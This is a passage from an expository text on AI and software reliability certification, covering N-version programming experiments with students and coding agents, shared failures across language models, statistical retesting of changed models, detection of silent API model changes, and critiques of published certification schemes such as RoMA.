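On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Knight and Leveson calculated how many such inputs to expect if the programs failed independently. They subtracted from 1 the chance that no program fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 126 inputs in a million. The observed count was 100 standard deviations higher, so they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

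Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so shared teaching does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. Both failed on 325 of the same inputs, but only about two shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, two students wrote code to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and both forgot one possible arrangement of the points. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and the first program failed every time the second did. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later found that even different mistakes could cause failures on the same inputs, because some special cases were difficult in several parts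 of the problem.

### The critics and the replies

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main complaint was that the students had worked too casually, without a required development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which served only as a screen. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, though Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly's inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson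 in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

The critics said their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had reached a different result, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a voter compares outputs, and different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no published evidence that the UCLA team had tested whether the versions failed independently.

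Another argument was that the anti-missile problem, with its six-page specification, left little room for different designs. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, but some of that length came from prescribed algorithms, which gave the programmers less freedom. Knight and Leveson considered both problems small by industrial standards.

Joseph had a better point about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed and the voter could detect the problem. They replied that a system that must keep operating still fails if it produces no result. That is true of flight controls, but not of a railway signal that can safely turn red when the programs disagree.

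A NASA-led experiment soon repeated the central finding. Four universities produced 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

Knight and Leveson claimed less than the critics suggested. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one problem and advised against relying on it where lives are at stake, but they did not say that voting was useless.

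### Eckhardt and Lee on shared difficulty

In December 1985, a month before Knight and Leveson's journal paper, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation of why separate teams are not enough. Let d(x) be the *difficulty* of input x, the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams that never communicate produce programs that both fail on x with probability d(x)². To get the chance that both fail on a random input, average over all inputs:

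chance that both fail = average of d(x)² = (average of d(x))² + variance of d(x)

The first term is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, joint failures are therefore more common than they would be under independence, even if the teams are completely separate. The equation is the same as for repeated samples of one model, with teams in place of random draws.

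Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 10%, and the rest never cause a failure. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average. If programs failed independently, two would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on one in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%). A majority of three fails on 0.028% of inputs, so voting cuts failures by a factor of 3.6. Under independence, the factor would be more than 300.

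Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that teams using different methods could do better. If the difficulty is d₁(x) under one method and d₂(x) under another, then

chance that both fail = average of d₁(x) × average of d₂(x) + covariance of d₁(x) and d₂(x)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method has a difficulty of 10% on 1% of inputs:

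| Hard inputs under the two methods | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| The same 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unrelated, so that 0.01% of inputs are hard for both | 1 in 1 million |
| Entirely separate | 0 |

In the last case, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Using a different method for each program is also never worse than the average of using each method for both, because the product of two numbers cannot exceed the average of their squares. But a developer cannot learn from the equation which methods have different hard inputs. Changing the programming language or the team may leave the same inputs difficult.

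### Hatton's case for voting anyway

Majority voting can still help when programs' failures are far from independent. In the 1986 data, the programs failed an average of 702 times each in a million tests. A majority vote of three programs failed an average of 37 times, taken over every possible group of three. If failures had been independent, that average would have been about one.

Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalyzed the same data and judged the gain worthwhile. Daniels and Tudor quote his estimate that a three-version vote was 5 to 9 times better on average than a single version. The published counts give a factor of 19 for the simple average, but one poor program caused half of the single-program failures, so the size of the gain depends on the method of averaging. Hatton argued that voting is preferable where failure has serious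 consequences, because nobody knows how to write one really good version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that diverse software had been more reliable on average in experiments.

A buyer still has to compare voting with other uses of the same money. Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, so the money for two average programs might have been better spent on finding or writing one like those six. Knight and Leveson knew of only one study that had compared voting with an alternative.

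Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was promoting separately developed software for flight controls, while the US Federal Aviation Administration disagreed. They added that separate development cannot protect against a mistake in the requirements, because every team receives the same ones.

### The experiment with coding agents

Producing 27 programs once took a class of students at each of two universities. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct software, can now do it cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. The study used five agent systems with 23 models between them, and each model had to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program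 that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

The table sets the two experiments side by side. The figures for independent voting follow from the published failure counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
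| Number predicted by independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents wrote better individual programs than the students, but gained much less from voting because their mistakes were more alike. Among the 21 programs with any failures, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen programs with identical failures, plus one other pair, would produce that number. The identical pairs included programs written in different languages and by different agent systems.

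Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average failure count fell by two-thirds, but much of that came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for one program would be 173, not far above the 131 for a vote of three. Ron and colleagues also count 11,844 groups of three, 68% of the total, whose majority vote never failed. Of these, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the third could not have changed the result.

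Choosing a good agent would have worked better than voting. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs. A developer could not have known this before the test, but would also need the same million inputs to show that a particular vote was reliable.

The study covers one specification and one program from each combination. The specification has been public for decades, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as a possible reason for shared mistakes. A few failures depend on how the reference program implements an ambiguous rule for comparing angles, so those outputs might have counted as correct under another reference program.

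### Shared errors between language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more problems. The study tested 12 models on 224 competition problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. It used three styles of prompt and sampled five programs for each combination of model, language and style. It dropped programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest through about 30 tests per problem.

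For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each program failed. The number of shared failures was significantly higher than expected for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

Voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. (By the paper's overall counts, about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging by problem may account for the difference, but the comparisons between groups are safer to rely on than the levels.) The next table gives the share of the gain from independent failures that voting actually achieved:

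| Programs in the vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one prompt style | 41% | 42% |
| From different prompt styles | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the fewest failures, and voting with programs from those two achieved 59% of the possible gain with three votes and 69% with five. Weak models tended to fail the same tests, while stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models but recurred from one sample to the next.

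Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of problems, and its best partnership, with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%.

Programs with different failure patterns sometimes shared the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem about connections on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals such as the grid's size and ignored how the values were arranged. Majority voting would benefit from the differences on these tests, but might not on others.

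These results probably do not hold exactly for the newest models, which the study left out partly because of cost. Nogueira and colleagues also removed problems that nearly all programs solved or failed, so the size of the voting gain applies only to problems of medium difficulty. Their measure of chance treats all tests of the same type as equally hard, so when programs fail together because a test is hard, as Eckhardt and Lee described, it counts this as shared failure. This is right for a voter, because a wrong majority does the same harm whatever caused the programs to agree.

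Both 2026 studies concern code, which a program can check. They do not show how often different models would invent the same allergy in a discharge summary. In Wang's benchmark comparisons, the same inputs tended to be hard for both models. This suggests that such errors would also overlap, but only a test on hospital records could measure by how much.

### Testing the voted system

Testing each model separately gives little assurance about their majority vote. Suppose tests show that each of three models fails on at most 1% of inputs. If the models fail independently, the majority is wrong on at most about 0.03% of inputs. If they don't, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is worse than using one model alone. This is because the three models can have a total of three failures per 100 inputs, and two failures on the same input are enough to make the majority wrong.

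A tester also can't save time by measuring joint failures separately. Butler and Finelli point out that the system fails whenever two of its three versions fail together, so each pair's joint failure rate can't exceed the limit for the whole system. Showing this takes as many trials as testing the system itself. They describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

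The developer should therefore measure joint failures to design the vote, and then certify the result as a single system:

1. Draw pilot inputs from the operational profile, run every candidate model on all of them, and record which outputs fail on which inputs.
2. Count the inputs on which a majority would have been wrong, and compare the count with the failures of the best single model.
3. Fix the models, prompts, number of votes, rule for agreement and response to ties.
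4. Test the complete system on new inputs, treating one whole vote as one trial and judging only the answer it releases.

Suppose three models fail on 30, 40 and 50 of 1,000 pilot inputs. If their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong on about five inputs. If it is wrong on 25, voting is only slightly better than using the best model alone, and costs about three times as much to run. If it is wrong on 35, voting is worse than using the best model.

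If all the votes come from one model, several runs per pilot input are enough to predict the result. For an input with f failures in n runs, the unbiased estimate of the chance that a majority of three fails is

[C(f, 2) × (n − f) + C(f, 3)] / C(n, 3)

If an input fails in six of ten runs, 80 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain at least two failures, so the estimated failure rate of a three-run vote on that input is 67%. The developer averages these estimates over all pilot inputs to get the failure rate of the vote. This calculation assumes that wrong answers always agree. If they can differ, the developer should draw groups of three from the stored outputs and apply the actual voting rule.

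The final test of a voting system takes no more trials than the test of a single model. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the system must release an acceptable answer in each of 2,995 votes. If the hospital summarizer made three drafts of each summary and released one, the two extra drafts would add about $330 to the test's cost at the earlier prices. The two physicians' review would still cost $150,000, since they would read only the released summaries.

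If a system abstains when the votes disagree, its claim also needs to limit the share of inputs left unanswered. Otherwise the system could meet any limit on wrong answers by answering almost nothing.

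## Keeping the certificate valid when the system changes

A certificate covers only the version that was tested, whether that is a single model or a vote among several. The hospital summarizer's claim expires as soon as anyone changes the model, prompt or settings. This rule is safe, but even a small change then requires another 2,995 clean trials. The company and the hospitals can agree beforehand on less demanding checks for changes that should do no harm.

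### Deciding what to retest

New weights or a new temperature change the token probabilities directly. A new system prompt, tool or retrieved document changes the model's input. A safety filter changes which outputs reach the user. Under the summarizer's claim, an empty summary is a serious error, so a filter that blocks too much raises the failure rate.

Serving software can matter as much as the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 18% when served with vLLM but much less with another program, which suggests a bug in vLLM.

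The company can take each change through these steps:

1. If the change cannot affect the model's input, its calculations or the released output, keep the certificate.
2. If the change should leave outputs identical, run both versions on random inputs with the same seeds and repeatable arithmetic. Keep the certificate if every output matches.
3. If the change should leave the failure rate about the same, compare the two versions' failures. Keep the certificate only if any increase is within a limit agreed beforehand.
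4. Otherwise, run a new acceptance test.

| Change | Usual check |
|---|---|
| Billing page | None |
| Reorganized server code | Match outputs bit for bit |
| New hardware, serving software or compressed weights | Compare failures |
| Stricter safety filter | Compare failures, including wrongly blocked outputs |
| Small edit to the system prompt or temperature | Compare failures |
| New model, new tool or rewritten prompt | New acceptance test |
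| Routine updates to retrieved data | None if the original test sampled such updates, otherwise a new acceptance test |

Checking whether the old and new versions produce identical outputs requires no judge. If their summaries match on each of 29,956 randomly chosen records, we can be 95% confident that they differ less than once in 10,000 summaries. The change would then add at most 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

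### McNemar's test

Suppose the company edits the summarizer's prompt and wants to know whether minor mistakes, such as a missing follow-up date, have become more common. It runs both versions on the same 2,000 records:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,890 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 60 |

The failure rate has risen from 4.0% to 4.5%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 50 records on which the versions disagree. If both versions had the same failure rate, each would be equally likely to be the one that fails on any of these records. The chance that the new version would fail on at least 30 of the 50 is then 10%, so the increase is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

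Finding no significant difference does not show that the new version is as good as the old one, because a small test often misses a real difference. If the summarizer's serious errors rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, McNemar's test on 3,000 records would miss the change about 86% of the time, because it needs at least five disagreements between the versions, all in the same direction, to reach significance.

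### A permitted increase in the failure rate

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Drug regulators use such tests to compare treatments. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes them from equivalence tests, which limit the difference in both directions. A certificate only needs to limit increases in the failure rate, because fewer failures are welcome.

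Let b be the number of records on which only the new version fails, c the number on which only the old one fails, and n the total. Then

increase = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here the increase is 0.50 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.35. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give a standard error of 0.64. The 95% upper bound is 0.50 + 1.645 × 0.35, or 1.08 points. If the hospitals allow an increase of at most one point, the new version narrowly fails.

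Now suppose the company tests 4,000 records and every count doubles:

| Records | Measured increase, in points | McNemar's test, chance of so many new failures | 95% upper bound on the increase, in points | Verdict with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 10% | 1.08 | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 2.8% | 0.91 | Acceptable |

With the larger test, the new version is significantly worse but still acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's stricter convention allows only a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting a treatment, but it would lead to the same verdicts here.

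The agency also warns that an insensitive trial makes treatments look more alike than they are. An insensitive judge does the same to two versions of a system. If it misses half of all failures, a true increase of 1.5 percentage points in the failure rate will appear as 0.75.

Small permitted increases in the failure rate can also add up. Ten updates that each add half a percentage point would raise the rate by five points, even if each update passed when compared with the version before it. The company should therefore compare every update with the originally certified version.

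When failures are rare, comparing the new version with the old one can take more trials than a new acceptance test. The failure rate cannot rise by more than the share of records on which only the new version fails. Showing that this share is at most 0.05% takes 5,990 records with no such failure, twice as many as a new test of the 0.1% limit. The original test must also have shown a failure rate far enough below the limit to allow for the increase.

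The comparison can still cost less than a new test if the versions usually agree. If a program finds the same allergies, medicines, doses and main diagnosis in both summaries for 95% of the 5,990 records, physicians need to read only the new summaries for the other 300 or so. That would cost about $15,000 instead of $150,000, assuming the program extracts those details correctly.

### Small losses in compressed models

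Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used an exact one-sided form of McNemar's test to look for damage from *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They ran most models on 25,282 benchmark questions and Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282.

The first changes tested, such as rerunning the same model or moving it to different hardware, should have been harmless. Rounding differences changed the verdict on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, but the verdicts changed in both directions and the test raised no alarm. A rule that rejected a model for any changed verdict would have rejected an unchanged model.

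Two versions of the 70B model show the difference between significance and non-inferiority:

| Quantized part | Loss of accuracy, in points | Flagged as significantly worse? | 95% upper bound on the loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and calculations | 0.20 | No | 0.41 |
| Stored attention data | 0.29 | Yes | 0.52 |

If a customer permitted a loss of 0.3 points, neither version would qualify, including the one that the test did not flag.

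Kübler and colleagues used three tests to combine results across benchmarks. The first pools all the questions, the second uses the largest drop on any one benchmark, and the third combines the benchmarks' separate results. They raise an alarm if any test is significant at 5%, so the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 15%. They describe 0.3 points as a detectable loss, but their rule also flagged one version that lost only 0.11 points overall, because two of the tests were sensitive to losses on individual benchmarks.

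They also suggest dropping questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these rarely affect the comparison. Doing so nearly halved one benchmark and kept 86% of the changed verdicts for one compressed model. The shortened test can't provide a certificate's failure rate estimate, because the remaining questions no longer represent real use.

### Comparing outputs without a judge

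Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare what two sets of outputs mean instead of how often they fail:

1. Sample the same number of outputs from each version for one prompt.
2. Use another model to turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar each pair of outputs is.
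3. Measure how far the similarities between versions differ from the similarities within the old version.
4. Shuffle the outputs between the two groups many times, and count how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

Rauba and colleagues divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among the prompts they test. With 20 prompts and an overall risk of 5%, the threshold for each prompt is 0.25%, and a test needs at least 399 shuffles to reach it. They let the user choose the number of outputs and do not state the smallest change the test can detect. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports that no single sample size works for every case, because more varied outputs need more samples.

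The test can miss large differences. In one comparison, it found no significant difference between the answers of GPT-4 and those of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. Rauba and colleagues say that such a result does not mean the output distributions are identical. In another experiment, they changed patient details that should have altered the medical advice. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of these changes, depending on the model. Some of the misses may come from the models rather than the test, because a model that doesn't use a patient's cholesterol level gives the same advice whatever the level.

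A significant difference doesn't mean the new version is worse, either. The test could flag a version that explains its advice more clearly, but miss one that invents an allergy once in 1,000 summaries.

### Silent changes behind an interface

Customers can also test a rented model for changes that its provider has not announced. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared rented Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. With about ten outputs for each of 20 to 25 prompts, their test had a median detection rate of 77% for deliberate alterations, with false alarms limited to 5%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and warned that differences in serving software can produce false results.

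Newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They compared successive 24-hour periods and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. No provider confirmed one, and only 23% of the services on a large marketplace return the probabilities the method needs.

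In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from the output alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature 0, so the answer varies between runs. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Using up to five such prompts and three outputs per prompt each day, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

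A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompts and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but its test needs a trusted copy of the original model for comparison.

These methods detect changes in the model but do not show whether failures have increased. The company should return to the retest procedure after an alarm, but the absence of an alarm does not prove that the system is still safe. For example, a one-letter prompt would not reveal a fault in the summarizer's search tool.

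### Audits and late reports

The company also needs to check real outputs. The two hospitals produce about 12,000 summaries a month, and physicians could audit a random sample:

| True failure rate | Serious errors per month | Chance that 100 audits find any | Chance that 1,000 audits find any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 200 | 60 | 39% | 99% |
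| 1 in 100 | 120 | 63% | almost 100% |

Even if the system fails at ten times the permitted rate, more than a third of 100-summary audits will find no failures. A clean audit of that size shows only that the rate is below 3%.

Any summary can prompt a complaint, but complaints arrive late. If staff discover only half of all serious errors within a month, two reports of serious errors in last month's summaries suggest there were about four. Staff may never discover some errors. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A certifier can therefore suspend a certificate because of complaints, but can't justify keeping it just because there are none.

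### Alarms and suspension

One error is not a reason to suspend the certificate. A summarizer with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, well within its limit, would still make about 15 serious errors a year.

A running score called CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, can detect when failures become too frequent. It uses the logarithm of the ratio in Wald's sequential test but never falls below zero, so years of good results can't offset later failures. With a good rate of 1 in 10,000 and a bad rate of 1 in 1,000, each failure adds 2.3 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.0009. If the alarm level is 3, two failures within about 1,800 audited summaries trigger the alarm.

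| Summaries audited | Average time to an alarm at 1 in 1,000 | Average time to a false alarm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a month | 22 months | Nearly 60 years |
| 100 a day | 22 days | About 2 years |
| All 400 a day | 5 to 6 days | About 6 months |

With 100 audits a month, the certificate would usually expire before the alarm sounded. Having physicians read all 400 summaries each day would cost $20,000 a day at the earlier prices. The automated judge could screen them for about $20 a day, plus the cost of having physicians check the ones it flags. If the judge still catches 80% of serious errors, the alarm would sound after about a week on average.

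The company should write the suspension rule into the claim before the system enters service:

The certificate is suspended if the CUSUM score reaches 3, if anyone changes the system without completing the agreed check, if the company cannot explain a change-detection alarm within two days, or if it misses a week of audits. During a suspension, a physician checks every summary before use. The certificate resumes only after the current version passes a new acceptance test.

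A missed audit has to count toward an alarm, because otherwise the company could avoid alarms by skipping audits. If the company traces an alarm to a change in the system, it still has to put that change through the retest procedure.

### Which old results still count

Old test results still apply in full if the change cannot affect the output. Otherwise, they apply only to the parts of the system that the change doesn't affect. Suppose ordinary software sends geriatric patients, who make up 10% of use, to a new prompt and everyone else to the old one. The old results still apply to everyone else, but the company has to test the geriatric prompt separately. If it tested 299 geriatric records and found no failures, it could bound that prompt's failure rate at 1%. That could still add up to 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is the claim's entire limit.

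Failures found in a test cannot be counted as passes after they are fixed. Suppose the summarizer always fails on 0.2% of records, each for a different reason. A test of 2,995 records finds about six failures, and the developers fix only those six. The repaired version passes all 2,995 records, but its true failure rate is still about 0.2%, twice the limit. It would pass a zero-failure test on 2,995 new records only about once in 400 attempts.

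A repair does more good when several failures share a cause. The mathematician I. J. Good published a useful estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next input fails for a new reason ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / number of trials

If the six failures have six different causes, the estimated rate of failures from causes not yet seen is 6/2,995, or 0.2%, so fixing those six causes would barely lower the failure rate. If all six came from one misread table, the estimate would be zero, and repairing that fault might remove most failures. Because this is only an estimate and the repair may have caused new errors, the repaired version still needs an acceptance test on new records. The six old failures are useful as regression tests.

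## How published certification schemes hold up

The hospital summarizer's certificate is a made-up example, but researchers have published schemes for certifying real systems. Levy and Perl test small changes to an input, Chaudhary and colleagues test prompts drawn by a program, and Mohandas tests repeated answers to one prompt. A buyer can check each scheme for the same details the summarizer's claim needed: what counts as a trial, which inputs the test covers, what the scheme assumes and what number it certifies.

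### Setting the limit before measuring

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, divide certification into two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of changes to an input that the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera or different wording. The developer then tests whether the system meets the limit, and an outside body can repeat the test.

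They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit. Society accepts some accidents in return for faster travel, and no engineering calculation can determine how many are acceptable. If the developer chooses the number, that judgment is hidden in the design, and the people affected by it can't contest it.

Neither the EU's draft Annex 22 nor the FDA's discussion paper sets a maximum failure rate, and Levy and Perl find none in the EU AI Act or NIST's risk management framework. Their argument for a public limit doesn't depend on their measuring tools, since an authority could set the limit and use an ordinary zero-failure test for the second stage.

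The claim that a retest against the same limit either confirms or defeats the certificate goes too far. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit fails a zero-failure test about 78% of the time. The authority would therefore also have to specify the confidence level, the acceptance plan and how repeated tests are treated.

### RoMA's normal curve

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for image classifiers. It estimates how often a random small change to one image causes a confident mistake:

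1. Make hundreds or thousands of randomly changed copies of the image.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal curve, using the Anderson-Darling test. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a suitable power, and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
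4. Use the curve's average and standard deviation to calculate the share of scores above a chosen threshold.

In one example with 10,000 copies, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the estimated failure rate is about 4%.

The classifier gets about half of these copies wrong, because it always outputs a label that has more than 50% confidence, even if that label is wrong. RoMA reports 4% because it ignores mistakes made with less than 60% confidence. Levy and Perl use the same symbol for this confidence threshold and for the acceptable failure probability, and they don't ask the authority to set the threshold separately.

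RoMA uses the normal curve to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, so its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits the scores. In Levy and Katz's tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 13% of images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. Passing the Anderson-Darling test, which Levy and Katz argue guarantees a sound result, means only that the sample did not clearly depart from the curve, and a sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about events that happen once in a million.

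The sample can also miss a small region where the classifier is confidently wrong, as with forecasts from a small test. The sampled scores might still fit a curve that implies a very low failure rate, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could then certify an unsafe system.

Small errors in the estimated standard deviation matter even when the curve is exactly normal. A failure rate of one in a billion puts the threshold about six standard deviations above the average. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, the true failure rate is more than five times as high. With 300 copies, the estimate is typically off by about 4%.

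### Agreement with exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the whole input space into regions and calculates the exact share that fails. On six small artificial networks, their results differed by at most one percentage point.

The failure rates of those networks ranged from 10.6% to 95%. Running 10,000 random inputs and counting the failures would estimate such rates about as well, so the comparison did not test whether RoMA can extrapolate to rare events. An error of one percentage point is also ten million times larger than a failure-rate limit of one in a billion.

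Exact Count reached its 24-hour time limit on all five ACAS Xu networks in the comparison. Levy and Perl give ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each, as an example of networks small enough for exact counting. RoMA finished each of the five in under 16 minutes and estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%, but there were no exact figures to check them against.

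The language-model tests used two versions of BERT, a small model trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When Levy and colleagues replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores did not follow a normal curve even after the transformation. The estimates from 500 sentences were still within 0.2 percentage points of the results from testing every possible one-letter error in all 1,821 sentences. However, the failure rates were again high, at 5% to 6%.

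Levy and Perl accept that a certificate can't rest on such agreement when the scores are not normally distributed. They suggest redefining the permitted changes until the scores are, for example by testing substitutions of similar words instead of typing errors. The certificate would then cover changes that suit the method but not the typing errors that users would still make.

RoMA also needs a confidence score for every possible label. A discharge summary has no labels, so the hospital could use RoMA on a filter that sorts summaries into "release" and "block", but not on the summarizer.

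### From single images to a braking system

A companion tool called gRoMA averages RoMA's results over many inputs. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) ran it on 100 images from each of ten categories. The average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, where 100% would mean that no change caused a failure. But the permitted error was five percentage points, so even the airplane result supports only a failure rate below about 5%. The tool also skips any image that the classifier gets wrong before any change, so the scores don't reflect the classifier's 6.3% error rate on unaltered test images.

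Levy and colleagues calculated that the chance of exceeding the five-point error was below 0.16% in every category. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the scores can never cross. A score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but they set the limits at five standard deviations on either side of the average. With the full range and 100 images, the inequality shows only that the chance of the average score being more than five points too high is at most 61%.

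Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency brake that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They describe the test but report no number of images, measured failure rate or pass-or-fail result. They call the example a proof of concept and say that full validation would require certifying a real system.

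The example also compares an hourly limit with a probability per changed image. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and one misread picture counts as a failure, the system has 108,000 chances to fail each hour. Meeting the hourly limit could then require a failure rate of at most about 1 in 100 trillion pictures.

Even one in a billion per picture is far out of reach with Hoeffding's inequality. For a limit L and confidence 1 − alpha, a sample without any failures must contain

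n = ln(1/alpha) / (2L²)

trials. At 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10^18, compared with 4.6 × 10^9 for the exact zero-failure test. At a million pictures a second, the first test would take 73,000 years and the second 77 minutes. Levy and Perl do warn that the inequality is conservative and may keep safe systems from being certified.

### Prompts drawn from a written distribution

Lumos, the specification language from Chaudhary and colleagues, counts passes and failures and applies the two-sided Clopper-Pearson method, so it needs no assumption about how scores are distributed. Some of the same researchers had earlier built separate certifiers, known as QuaCer, for particular properties. One tested whether a model's answers change with the group a person belongs to, and another tested reading comprehension with questions built from a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by their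 relationships. Lumos can express these tests and tests of whole conversations.

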